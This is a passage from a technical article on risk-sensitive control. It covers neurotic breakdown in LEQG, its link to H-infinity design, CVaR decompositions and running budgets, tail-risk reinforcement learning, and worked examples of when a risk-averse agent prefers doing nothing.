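Adding random noise to the control input also lowers the threshold. Jang studies a controller that adds Gaussian noise to its own input, as learning agents do to explore and as some control systems do to detect tampering. If the cost is computed from the actual, noisy input, the best gain is the same as without the added noise, but a second condition must also hold for the objective to be finite. In the one-step example with all parameters equal to 1, input noise of variance 1 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.38.

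Researchers who study costs over an unlimited time usually just call it "breakdown". In *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps*, Arapostathis and Biswas (2019) use the word for any θ at which the best long-run exponential risk is infinite, and they stress the need to find the range of θ that avoids it. No general formula gives this range, but for linear systems it has a clear meaning in terms of worst-case design.

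### The link to H-infinity control

H-infinity control limits how much a system can amplify a disturbance. In the scalar problem, the squared amplification is the sum of all x² + u² divided by the sum of all w², when the system starts at the target. The designer looks for the controller that minimizes the largest possible ratio.

For a controller with a fixed gain k, the worst disturbance is either a constant push or a push that alternates in sign at every step. The constant push produces a ratio of (1 + k²)/k², and the alternating one produces (1 + k²)/(2 − k)². The risk-neutral gain of 0.618 gives a ratio of 3.62 against the constant push, while a gain of 1 gives a ratio of 2 against both. A lower gain does worse against the constant push and a higher one does worse against the alternating push, so 1 is the best fixed gain. No other kind of controller has a worst-case ratio below 2.

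Over a long run with noise of variance 1, the exponential risk of a linear controller is finite only while θ is below the reciprocal of the controller's largest squared amplification. The risk-neutral controller's score therefore becomes infinite at θ = 1/3.62, or 0.28. As θ rises further, the scores of more controllers become infinite. The last is the most robust controller, which has a gain of 1 and a largest squared amplification of 2. Neurotic breakdown occurs when its score also becomes infinite, at θ = 1/2, or 0.5.

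The match arises because a larger θ and, in H-infinity design, a stricter limit on amplification both reduce the penalty on the opponent's disturbances in the game. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) restates the classical result that a level of amplification is achievable exactly when the corresponding game has a finite value. Setting that level too low therefore causes the same breakdown as setting θ too high. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching* (2026) makes this point for systems that switch at random between regimes, where there may be no controller that meets an overly strict limit.

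Economists use the same relation for decision makers who distrust their models. In QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, the robustness parameter is the negative reciprocal of the risk-sensitivity parameter.

A controller tuned with θ close to breakdown is nearly the worst-case controller, whatever the probabilities in the model, so the last part of the range of θ offers designers little that is new. Designers who want a worst-case controller can get one directly with H-infinity methods.

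### Euphoria, bounded costs and heavy tails

Whittle calls the opposite extreme euphoria. A controller with a negative θ seeks risk, and Moehle defines euphoric breakdown as the point at which θ is so negative that the best exponential risk is minus infinity. This can only happen when rewards are unbounded. If costs are never negative, exp(θC) lies between 0 and 1 for every negative θ, so its average is finite and the exponential risk cannot fall below zero. This is why Jang finds that a risk-seeking LEQG controller never breaks down. But if the controller receives a reward of ½Gz², rather than a penalty, for finishing at a distance z from the target, the average of exp(θC) becomes infinite once θ is at or below −1/(GΣ), and every action looks infinitely good.

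Moehle describes neurotic breakdown as a special kind of infeasibility. Unlike a conflict between safety constraints, it can occur in a problem with no constraints and a finite cost in every possible outcome.

If the cost can never exceed some number M, neurotic breakdown is impossible, because exp(θC) is at most exp(θM) and so the exponential risk is at most M for every θ. Roulet and colleagues also note that the objective is always well defined when the dynamics are bounded. Since every real machine has physical limits, breakdown might seem to be an artefact of the Gaussian model that disappears once the designer cuts off the tail.

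The cut-off makes the score finite, but above the old threshold the score mostly reflects where the designer chose to cut the tail. In the one-step example with u = x, cutting off the noise at six standard deviations reduces the shock's contribution to the risk at θ = 1 from infinity to 1.6. At θ = 2 the contribution is 8.0, and moving the cut-off to eight standard deviations raises it to 14.9, even though shocks larger than six standard deviations occur only about twice in a billion trials. Bounded costs also allow a different failure. In the problems van den Broek and colleagues study, the best control becomes no control as θ goes to infinity.

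When costs are unbounded, the threshold depends on how quickly the tail of the noise shrinks compared with how quickly the cost grows. Al Ahdab and Leth work out two cases in which states are never negative and costs are linear. With Poisson noise, which describes random counts such as arrivals, the exponential risk is finite on any finite horizon however large θ is, because the probabilities of large counts shrink faster than any exponential. With inverse-Gaussian noise, which is positive and skewed and has an exponential tail, there is a threshold. The risk from the noise rises only to twice the noise's mean as θ approaches the threshold, and is infinite just beyond it. A designer watching the score would therefore get no warning of breakdown, unlike in the LEQG problem, where the risk climbs steeply first.

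With heavier-tailed noise, no positive θ is safe. If the cost is quadratic and the noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks like exp(−|w|), then exp(θC) has an infinite average for every positive θ. The cost itself still has a finite mean and variance, and a risk-neutral controller works normally. The average of exp(θC) is also infinite for every positive θ when the cost is linear and the noise has a power-law tail.

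### A flying robot in the wind

A designer most needs caution when noise is heavy-tailed and skewed. Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints*, object that the exponential cost excludes such noise, and they test that cost on a simulated robot flying in a horizontal plane. The state is the robot's position and velocity along two axes, and the controller sets its acceleration while wind pushes it.

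In the first simulation, the controller observes the full state for 5,000 steps. Along one axis the wind is usually moderate, with a mean of 30 and a variance of 30, but with probability 20% it is a gust with a mean of 80 and a variance of 60. Along the other axis it is weak, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. All the controllers first cancel the average wind and then respond to what remains.

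The LEQG controller breaks down at about θ = 0.001276. This threshold is so small because it is inversely proportional to the variance of the wind along the strong axis, which is about 436 including the jumps between the wind's two modes. Below the threshold, LEQG controls the state more strictly than the risk-neutral controller does, but gusts still cause large deviations. This is a hard test for LEQG because its theory assumes Gaussian noise. Tsiamis and colleagues gave it only the covariance of the wind and call the comparison heuristic. The comparison shows what LEQG misses under skewed noise, but not how it performs under the Gaussian noise it was designed for.

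The second, fairer simulation runs for 3,000 steps with Gaussian wind (mean 0, variances 30 and 5), and the controller receives only noisy measurements of position. Tsiamis and colleagues record one penalty for deviations of the state and another for control effort. As θ rises to about 0.006, the state penalty falls and the effort penalty rises, which is the usual trade-off. Above 0.006, both penalties rise, and at θ = 0.01, close to breakdown, they are excessively large.

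The range between 0.006 and breakdown is therefore useless, since a lower θ gives better control for less effort. This is worse than in the scalar example, where extra effort always reduced the variance of the state a little. The difference is probably due to noisy sensors. With them, an LEQG controller acts on an estimate of the state that is pessimistic by design, so near breakdown some of the deviation it corrects exists only in the estimate, and the corrections then create real deviations. Tsiamis and colleagues note the bias in the estimate, but attribute the poor results more generally to a controller that treats random noise as an adversary.

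Results from one simulated robot don't show where the useless range begins in other systems, and the breakdown point varies widely. *State-Output Risk-Constrained Quadratic Control of Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2022) tests a system exposed to voltage shocks. LEQG outperforms the risk-neutral controller there but breaks down at θ = 0.05, which prevents further improvement. The paper concludes that LEQG is not a method that a designer can set up once and then leave alone.

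### A penalty that cannot break down

Tsiamis and colleagues propose to replace the exponential cost with a limit on surprise. Their controller minimises the mean cost, subject to a constraint on the predictive variance:

E Σ [xᵀQx − forecast of xᵀQx]² ≤ ε

The forecast is the expected state penalty given everything the controller knew one step earlier. A nonnegative multiplier μ sets the weight of the constraint, and a smaller ε requires a larger μ.

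When the controller sees the full state, the solution is simple. The designer runs the ordinary risk-neutral recursion with Q replaced by

Q_μ = Q + 4μQWQ

The added term is large in directions that are both heavily penalized and noisy. If the noise is skewed, the controller also applies a constant push away from the long tail. The ordinary recursion has a solution for any state penalty, however large, so no value of μ causes a breakdown. Under standard conditions, the controlled system is stable for every μ. The noise only needs a finite fourth moment, so it can follow many heavy-tailed distributions.

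In the first robot simulation, this controller's gain on position along the windy axis is 2.10, compared with 0.70 for the risk-neutral controller. Along the calm axis, the gains are closer, at 1.12 and 0.93. The robot also flies slightly upwind of its target. Large state penalties become much rarer, but the controller uses more effort and performs slightly worse in ordinary wind. In the second simulation, the controller with μ = 0.5 has about the same state penalties as LEQG at its best setting of θ = 0.006, and it uses less effort.

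In the scalar example with Q, R and W equal to 1, the predictive-variance method has a steady gain of 0.62 at μ = 0, 0.85 at μ = 1 and 0.98 at μ = 10, and the gain approaches 1 as μ grows. LEQG's exponential cost produces the same controllers between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. The advantage of predictive variance here is that μ can grow without limit, whereas θ has to stop at 0.5. With skewed noise or imperfect measurements, the two methods produce different controllers, and predictive variance has a more substantial advantage.

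The constraint covers only the next step, which Tsiamis and colleagues admit may make the controller short-sighted. The constraint also penalises costs that are lower than forecast as much as costs that are higher.

A large μ can be as excessive as a large θ. Tsiamis and colleagues describe a robot on a line that occasionally meets a gust. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a gust that moves the robot 10 units. The risk-neutral controller corrects for the average push of 1, so the robot ends each step at −1 without a gust or 9 with one. As μ goes to infinity, the correction approaches 5, halfway between no push and a full gust, and the robot ends at −5 or 5. The worst squared deviation falls from 81 to 25, but the average rises from 9 to 25. In the 90% of steps without a gust, the robot is five units off target only because of the controller's correction.

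## How are tail-risk measures applied to decisions made over many steps?

CVaR is finite whenever the cost has a finite mean, so a controller that minimises it cannot suffer neurotic breakdown. But CVaR is hard to minimise over many steps because the CVaR of a total cost, unlike the average, does not split into problems that can be solved one step at a time. Some attempts to split it give wrong answers, and others give controllers far more cautious than a designer would expect from their α.

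### Why the best action depends on past costs

The mean of a total cost is the cost of the current step plus the mean of the rest, and the mean of the rest is an average over the states the system might reach next. A designer can therefore work backwards and find the best action in each state once and for all:

V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + E[V_{t+1}(x′)] }

This is the Bellman equation. Money already spent is the same whatever the controller does next, so it has no effect on the choice.

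Most of the worst 5% of complete runs pass through states where things have already gone badly, so the worst 5% of runs are not made up of the worst 5% of continuations from each intermediate state.

Suppose the delivery robot must first cross a stretch where it breaks down with probability 10%, at a cost of 100. It then reaches the road from the earlier example, where the detour costs 10 and the shortcut costs 100 with probability 5%. With α = 20%, the four possible plans have the following scores.

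| After a clean first stretch | After a breakdown | Mean total cost | CVaR of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 20 | 60 |
| detour | shortcut | 19.5 | 57.5 |
| shortcut | detour | 15.5 | 77.5 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 15 | 75 |

The best plan takes the shortcut only after a breakdown. A breakdown puts the run among the worst 20% whatever the robot does next. CVaR is the average over that tail, so the robot should then choose the option with the lower mean. After a stretch without a breakdown, an accident would move the run into the tail, so the robot should avoid the shortcut.

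Suppose the robot breaks down and the designer then computes the CVaR of the remaining cost, again with α = 20%. The detour scores 10 and the shortcut 25, so the designer would now choose the detour, contrary to the original plan. Economists call such an objective time-inconsistent. A controller that recalculated at the road would always take the detour and score 60.

Static CVaR can also fail to penalize waste. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, by Bäuerle and Ott, shows this with a two-step example at α = 50%. Under both policies, the worst half of the runs incur a discounted cost of 0.4. In the other half, one policy incurs no further cost, while the other incurs an extra 0.2 after discounting, for no benefit. Both policies score 0.4 because CVaR at this level averages only the worst half of the runs.

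### A running budget

The remedy starts from the second CVaR formula given earlier, which minimises s + (1/α) E[max(C − s, 0)] over a threshold s.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, devised the formula minimised over s for choosing a portfolio. The minimising s is the VaR, so an investor can search over portfolios and s together without finding the VaR first. If a finite list of scenarios replaces the distribution, their portfolio problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

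They considered a single decision. Bäuerle and Ott extended the formula to many steps by swapping the order of the two minimisations:

min over policies of CVaR_α(C) = min over s of { s + (1/α) × min over policies of E[max(C − s, 0)] }

The inner problem is now about an average, so it can be split into steps if the controller treats s as a budget and tracks how much is left. The controller's state becomes the pair (x, s), and after a cost of c the budget falls to s − c. If later costs are discounted by a factor β per step, the new budget is (s − c)/β, which keeps it in the units of the current step. The only penalty comes at the end, for any amount over budget. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the controller needs no other information about the past, and that an optimal policy of this form exists under fairly mild conditions.

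The robot's best starting budget is 10. After a clean stretch, the detour uses up the budget exactly, while the shortcut has a 5% chance of overspending by 90. After a breakdown, the budget is −90 and every further unit of cost adds a unit of overspending, so the robot should minimise its average cost by taking the shortcut.

The designer still has to search over s. For a fixed policy, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is convex in s, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. This may no longer be true when the policy changes with s. In the robot example, the best score is 75 at s = 0, rises to 76.4 at s = 5, falls to 57.5 at s = 10 and reaches 102.5 at s = 100. A search that only moved downhill from s = 0 would stop immediately and recommend the shortcut in every case.

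Bäuerle and Ott point out that the budget also removes the inconsistency. If a designer fixes s instead of α and carries the remaining budget forward, every later recalculation will agree with the original plan. The α that corresponds to the remaining budget changes along the way.

The idea of adding a summary of the past to the state dates to at least 1977, according to Wang and Chapman. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also tracks the accumulated cost in an enlarged state. Enlarging the state makes computation harder because the budget can take any value over a wide range, so even a problem with a few states becomes one with a continuum of states.

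### The worst reweighting of outcomes

The search for something cheaper led to CVaR's dual formula, the worst case over models described earlier. For outcomes with costs C_i and probabilities p_i,

CVaR_α(C) = max over q of { Σ q_i C_i : 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and Σ q_i = 1 }

An imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities q. The opponent's best choice is to give the worst outcome its maximum probability, p_i/α, then do the same for the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1.

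Over several steps, the opponent divides this allowance along each path. If it multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the controller must evaluate what follows at the new level αξ. For the robot, α = 20% gives the opponent a maximum factor of 5. It uses the full factor on the breakdown, raising its probability from 10% to 50%. The level there becomes 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. The probability of the clean stretch falls from 90% to 50%, and the level there drops to 11%, where the shortcut scores 45. The best plan therefore scores ½ × 105 + ½ × 10 = 57.5, as before.

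This running risk level seems better to track than a budget because it always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover its range with a modest grid. In 2015 Chow and colleagues published a dynamic program that tracks it, and claimed that a single calculation would also give the best policies for every α. Many later algorithms build on this program, including some that plan the motion of automated vehicles.

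Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the program can miss the optimum no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample, stated in returns, has a single decision. The system starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B gives a return of 10. In state A, the controller chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and wins 100 with probability 60%. At α = 50%, the worst half of the outcomes averages −14 under the gamble and 0 under the certain return. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

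The error comes from the order of moves. In the true problem, the controller commits to a policy and the opponent then reweights the outcomes. The opponent puts a weight of 40% on state A if the controller chose the gamble, and 100% if it chose the certain return. The program lets the controller choose after seeing the weight, so it can answer a weight of 100% with the gamble, scoring 40, and a weight of 40% with the certain return, scoring 6. The opponent's best compromise is a weight of 60%, which gives a score of 4. Choosing second can never lower the controller's score, so the program may overestimate how safe a policy is but never underestimates it.

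Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, also show that one calculation cannot work for every α. In their example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with the same running level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. A rule based only on the state and the running level therefore cannot give the right action for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest.

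The decomposition still correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the running level, and Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition works for optimising VaR. Bäuerle and Ott's budget method is also unaffected by their result.

### Static and nested risk

A designer can also change the objective so that it does split. Nested CVaR replaces the average in the Bellman equation with CVaR:

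V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + CVaR_α(V_{t+1}(x′)) }

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* develops equations of this type for a broad class of risk measures, over both finite and discounted infinite horizons. The controller needs only the current state, and recalculating the plan later never changes it. But the objective is no longer the CVaR of the total cost, and the difference can be large.

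Suppose a task has three steps, each of which fails independently with probability 5%, and the cost is the number of failures. The mean cost is 0.15. With α = 5%, static CVaR is 1.15 and nested CVaR is 3. The table shows each version's probabilities after the opponent's reweighting.

| Failures | True probability | Static reweighting | Nested reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 13.5% | 85.5% | 0 |
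| 2 | 0.71% | 14.25% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.25% | 100% |

The nested calculation begins at the last step. The worst 5% of outcomes there are exactly the failures, so that step scores 1. The second and first steps each add another 1 for the same reason. The total, 3, is the score of a run in which all three steps fail, which happens once in 8,000 runs.

In the static version, the opponent has one factor of 20 for the whole run, while in the nested version it receives a new factor of 20 at every step. Over three steps these multiply to 8,000, which is just enough to make three failures certain. The gap between the two versions widens as the task gets longer. Over 100 such steps, the mean number of failures is 5, static CVaR is 9.9 and nested CVaR is 100.

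This affects how much a controller will sacrifice for safety. Suppose it can remove the risk of failure from every step by accepting a fixed loss per step. Under static CVaR, it will accept a loss of at most 0.38 per step in the three-step task and 0.10 in the 100-step task. The limit falls towards the expected loss of 0.05 as the task gets longer, because independent failures average out. Under nested CVaR, the controller will accept a loss of up to 1 per step, 20 times the expected loss, however long the task is.

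Retuning α helps only when the horizon is known, because the nested α that reproduces the static score depends on the number of steps. It is 13% for three steps but about 50% for 100 steps. At 50%, the measure covers half of the distribution, so it barely measures tail risk.

The two versions agree when all the uncertainty is in one step. They also agree in this task if failures are rare enough. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, for example, both give three steps a score of 0.06. They diverge when the chance of at least one failure over the run exceeds α, which happens in any long enough task with a constant failure rate.

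### Why an exponential cost needs no budget

Exponential risk avoids the choice between static and nested, because the two versions coincide. The exponential of a sum is a product, so costs turn into factors. Let W_t(x) be the lowest achievable average of exp(θ × remaining cost). Then

W_t(x) = min over u of { exp(θc(x, u)) × E[W_{t+1}(x′)] }

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives the recursion for exponential risk used earlier for LEQG problems. Past costs multiply every action's score by the same positive number, so they can't change which action is best. With θ = 0.02, the robot takes the detour whether or not it has broken down earlier.

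Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, treat both measures as members of one family, the optimized certainty equivalents. Exponential risk also has a formula with a budget:

ρ_θ(C) = min over s of { s + (1/θ) E[exp(θ(C − s)) − 1] }

Here the budget only multiplies every policy's objective by exp(−θs), which doesn't change how the policies rank. In the CVaR formula, however, max(C − s, 0) has a kink at s, so the controller has to track whether C is above or below s.

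Discounting spoils this convenience. If later costs carry a factor β per step, the remaining cost enters the exponential as θβC′, so what follows is a problem with a smaller risk aversion:

W(x; θ) = min over u of { exp(θc(x, u)) × E[W(x′; θβ)] }

After t steps, the effective aversion is θβ^t. For example, a robot with θ = 0.02 and β = 0.9 chooses between the same detour and shortcut once a day. The two options tie at an aversion of 0.0137, so the robot takes the detour for the first four days and the shortcut from the fifth day on, even though the road has not changed. If the designer restarts the calculation every morning with θ = 0.02, the robot takes the detour every day, so the discounted objective is also time-inconsistent.

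Economists usually avoid the fading by discounting inside the recursion. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, uses

V_t = min over u of { c + (1/θ) log E[exp(θβV_{t+1})] }

An earlier version by Hansen and Sargent puts β outside the logarithm, and Vitale notes that the two versions are equivalent after θ is rescaled by β. The same equation now applies at every step, but, as with nested CVaR, the controller no longer minimises the exponential risk of the discounted total.

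Vitale applies the equation to a central bank that sets interest rates to control inflation, and to a monopolist facing random demand. Risk aversion makes the bank react more aggressively and the monopolist produce more. Vitale remarks that risk aversion usually has the opposite effect in models with a single decision. For example, it makes a share trader with private information more cautious in a one-off auction but more aggressive over a sequence of auctions.

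### Learning the whole distribution

The methods described so far assume a known model. A learning agent has to estimate the tail from experience, and one family of algorithms does so by learning the entire distribution of future costs for each state and action.

Enwerem and colleagues represent the distribution of total cost by a set of quantiles. After each step, the program adds the observed cost to the discounted quantiles of the next state and treats the results as samples of the total cost from the current state. It then adjusts the current state's quantiles using an asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so the estimate settles where 90% of the samples lie below it. They add to this loss a penalty based on the CVaR of the costs of safety violations. In their simulations, the robot reached its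 goal more often and collided less than under risk-neutral methods.

Other programs fix a grid of possible returns and learn a probability for each grid point. Each update shifts the next state's return distribution by the observed reward and spreads the probabilities over the nearest grid points. The program can then compute CVaR from these probabilities.

An agent that learns a distribution still needs a budget. If it always picks the action with the lowest CVaR of the remaining cost at the same α, it will take the detour after a breakdown and score 60 in the earlier example. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors affect the tail of such a grid by carrying a threshold forward and subtracting each reward from it. This threshold is the same as the running budget.

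They also identify a case in which CVaR ranks policies exactly as the mean does. This happens when every run without a failure earns the same maximum return and failures are rarer than α, for example when α = 5% and each policy fails in fewer than 5% of runs. The ranking can depend on how the failures are distributed only if α is smaller than the failure rate.

VaR allows a neater method, since it decomposes correctly. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from a Bellman equation for the best α-quantile of the return:

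Q(x, u, α) = VaR_α[ r + γ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′, v) ]

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and v a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The random level reproduces the whole spread of later returns, so every episode contributes to the estimate. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels below α, which lets Luo and Delage add this term to a CVaR objective.

### Training on the worst episodes

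A policy gradient method skips the distribution and adjusts the policy directly. The agent runs N episodes with its current policy, which chooses actions at random with adjustable probabilities. It finds the α-quantile q of the returns and keeps only the episodes at or below it. The update follows the gradient

(1/αN) Σ over kept episodes of (R − q) × Σ over steps of ∇ log π(u|x)

where R is the return of the episode and π(u|x) is the probability of action u in state x. Since R − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, and most strongly those in episodes far below q.

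With α = 5% and 100 episodes, the agent updates on five episodes and discards the other 95, including all the successes. This can stall learning, as a later section explains. The policy also usually depends only on the current state. Such a policy is not optimal for static CVaR in general, but Luo and Delage point to a series of studies in which it performed well.

For very small α even a large batch may have almost nothing in the tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that flood engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They choose a moderately high cost u, fit a standard curve to the amounts by which episodes exceed it, and extrapolate. In the simplest case the excesses follow an exponential distribution with mean σ, and

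CVaR_α(C) ≈ u + σ[1 + log(P(C > u)/α)]

If 100 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 100, by an average of 20, the formula gives an average cost of 212 for the worst 0.1% of episodes. A direct estimate would use only one episode. When a statistical test rejects the curve at every threshold, the program uses the direct estimate instead.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin train neural networks to hedge a financial position. Their networks behave much like networks trained on the direct estimate under normal market conditions, and lose less in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested. This gain depends on the fitted curve, which describes costs higher than most of those the agent has seen.

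### Risk per period in the long run

Some systems, such as a power plant or a machine that needs periodic replacement, have no natural end. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of the single-period cost once the system has reached a steady state. This criterion does not depend on how bad periods are grouped, so a pump that fails on 18 scattered days a year scores the same as one that fails for 18 days in a row.

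The method learns from one continuous run and makes three updates after every period. First, it updates an estimate s of the VaR. With α = 5%, s rises by 0.95 of a small step when the cost C exceeds s and falls by 0.05 of that step otherwise, so the movements balance when 5% of costs lie above s. Second, it updates a table of long-run values for each state and action, using s + max(C − s, 0)/α in place of C. Third, it shifts the policy slightly towards the action with the lowest value. The policy has to move slowly because every change in it also changes the VaR.

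Wang, Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates track their targets as the policy changes. Their guarantee for the policy is weaker. The policy settles on a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late enough in training and the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer to the optimal CVaR on average than an earlier algorithm and changed its preferred actions less often.

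A per-period criterion can be as cautious as nested CVaR. If each period has a 5% chance of a failure that adds a cost of 1, the long-run CVaR at α = 5% is 1 per period, and the controller will accept a cost of up to 1 per period to remove the risk. Good periods do not offset bad ones because the criterion does not sum costs across periods.

### Language models

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response, and the language model learns to raise its average score. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant, introduced by Chaudhary and colleagues in 2024, that puts CVaR into this objective so that the model learns to avoid its lowest-scoring responses. If the score arrives only when the response is complete, the budget stays constant during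 the response, so the model does not need to track it.

Bourigault and colleagues use CVaR to test language models rather than train them. In their workflows, a model answers a question and then reviews the answer in further calls. Rare, severe errors matter most, but complete runs seldom reach the steps where they arise. Their method therefore queries steps individually, and more often queries those whose uncertainty most affects the tail. On financial questions with six calls per run, its CVaR estimates had a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than estimates from complete runs.

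## When is doing nothing the best choice for a risk-averse agent?

An agent can know every probability, calculate without error and still find that no action scores better than doing nothing. Inaction is then the correct solution to the problem the designer set. This requires a null action with a known, limited loss.

Suppose the delivery robot can stay in its depot, at a cost of 30 for the undelivered parcel. Suppose also that the detour usually costs 10, but that with probability 0.1% the robot crashes, at a cost of 1,000. The detour's average cost is about 11, so a risk-neutral robot delivers every parcel. The detour's CVaR is 10 + 0.99/α for any α of 0.1% or more, which exceeds 30 when α is below about 5%. At α = 4% the CVaR is 34.75, so the robot stays in the depot, although each refusal costs about 19 more on average than a delivery.

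If the list of actions is finite and every alternative to the null action has any chance of a higher cost, then the null action is optimal for some small enough α. Almost anything a physical machine does has such a chance.

### A bet of any size

If an agent can choose how much to risk, the risk measure determines whether it settles for a small amount.

Take a bet whose gain is Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The agent can take it at any size k, which multiplies the gain by k, and k = 0 means no bet. For gains, a higher CVaR is better. The worst 5% of a Gaussian distribution averages 2.063 standard deviations below the mean, so the full bet is worth

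1 − 2 × 2.063 = −3.13

If the bet is k times as large, so are its mean and standard deviation, and its value is −3.13k. This is negative for every positive k, so the agent bets nothing. A smaller stake doesn't help, because it shrinks the average gain and the losses in the tail by the same factor.

The same proportionality makes the agent reckless at larger values of α. Once the full bet has positive value, doubling the stake doubles that value, so the agent bets as much as it is allowed to. It switches from betting nothing to betting the maximum at an α of about 70%, and no α produces a moderate stake.

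Under exponential risk, the cost is −k on average with variance 4k², and for a Gaussian cost the mean-variance formula is exact:

ρ_θ = −k + 2θk²

The best bet size is k = 1/(4θ), so the agent takes the full bet at θ = 0.25, a quarter of it at θ = 1, and a fortieth at θ = 10. The bet shrinks as θ grows but never reaches zero.

The average gain grows in proportion to the stake k, while the risk penalty grows with k². For a very small stake, the penalty is negligible relative to the gain, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral and takes any bet with a positive mean. This also holds for other distributions, as long as exponential risk is finite for small stakes. Under CVaR, the tail penalty is proportional to the stake, so shrinking the stake doesn't make the penalty negligible relative to the gain.

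An exponential agent can still do nothing. If the bet is available only at full size, the agent refuses it once θ exceeds 0.5, and if there is a minimum stake m, it refuses once θ exceeds 1/(2m). If the losses have a power-law tail, inaction is the only choice with a finite score. The objective still ranks inaction above every other policy in that case, so this is not neurotic breakdown.

### When standing still is risky too

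Suppose the robot's parcels are sometimes urgent medicine, so that staying in the depot has a cost of 1,000 with probability 1% and 30 otherwise. At α = 4%, staying now scores 272.5 and the detour still scores 34.75, so the same aversion to risk that kept the robot in the depot now makes it take the detour. At α = 0.1%, both options score 1,000, and the robot has no reason to prefer either, even though a cost of 1,000 is ten times as likely if it stays.

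The danger of inaction need not have anything to do with the action. Suppose the agent in the betting example already faces a random gain or loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, whatever it does, and the bet is independent of it. At size k the total has mean k and standard deviation 2√(1 + k²), so its CVaR at α = 5% is

k − 4.125√(1 + k²)

This is highest at k = 0.25, so the agent that refused the bet at any size now takes a quarter of it, although α and the bet are the same. A small independent bet adds very little to an existing spread, so its average gain outweighs the extra risk. The exponential agent's stake stays at 1/(4θ), because the exponential risks of independent costs add up.

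A CVaR agent's refusal to bet at any size therefore depends on a perfectly safe starting point. If a designer models doing nothing as risk-free when it isn't, the agent can be too passive even by its own risk measure.

### The same bet many times

Suppose the agent must accept or refuse a whole run of n independent full-size bets. The total gain has mean n and standard deviation 2√n, so the static CVaR at α = 5% is n − 4.125√n. Nested CVaR, which reapplies the measure at every step, gives −3.13n.

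| Bets in the run | Chance of an overall loss | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 4 | 16% | −4.3 | −12.5 |
| 17 | 2.0% | −0.01 | −53.1 |
| 18 | 1.7% | 0.5 | −56.3 |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 58.7 | −312.5 |

The static agent refuses runs of up to 17 bets and accepts longer ones. The nested agent refuses runs of any length, even one of 100 bets that would earn 100 on average and lose money about once in 3.5 million attempts.

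An exponential agent also makes the same decision about a run of bets as about a single bet. With θ = 1, it refuses 100 full-size bets, just as it refuses one. If it can choose the size, it takes a quarter of each, and together these smaller bets are worth as much to it as a guaranteed gain of 12.5.

An agent that judges each step alone under CVaR can accept or refuse the same bets depending on how the designer defines a step. If the designer groups the bets into blocks of 18 and treats each block as one step, the nested agent values each block at 0.5 and accepts. Splitting the original bet into 100 independent pieces, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.2, lowers its nested value from −3.1 to −40. A robot that replans ten times a second can therefore be much more cautious than one that replans once a second, even with the same α and hazards.

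Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, simulated a similar series of gambles, in which each stage has a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. At α = 10%, the static values of one, two, three and four stages are −1, −0.2, 0.42 and 0.88, while the nested values are −1, −2, −3 and −4. The nested value falls linearly with the number of stages whenever α is below 20%. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some people may seem extremely averse to risk because they divide a decision into many stages and judge each one unfavourably. If so, encouraging them to consider the whole series at once should make them bolder, but the study did not test this on people.

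The case for accepting a long run depends heavily on the bets being independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of 5%, the static agent needs a run of at least 109 bets. At 6% it refuses runs of any length, because the shared part of the risk never averages out. A shared error in the agent's model has a similar effect, since overestimating the mean gain makes every bet worse than the agent expects. With shared risk or error, judging each step alone is closer to correct than the table suggests.

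### When one failure ends the run

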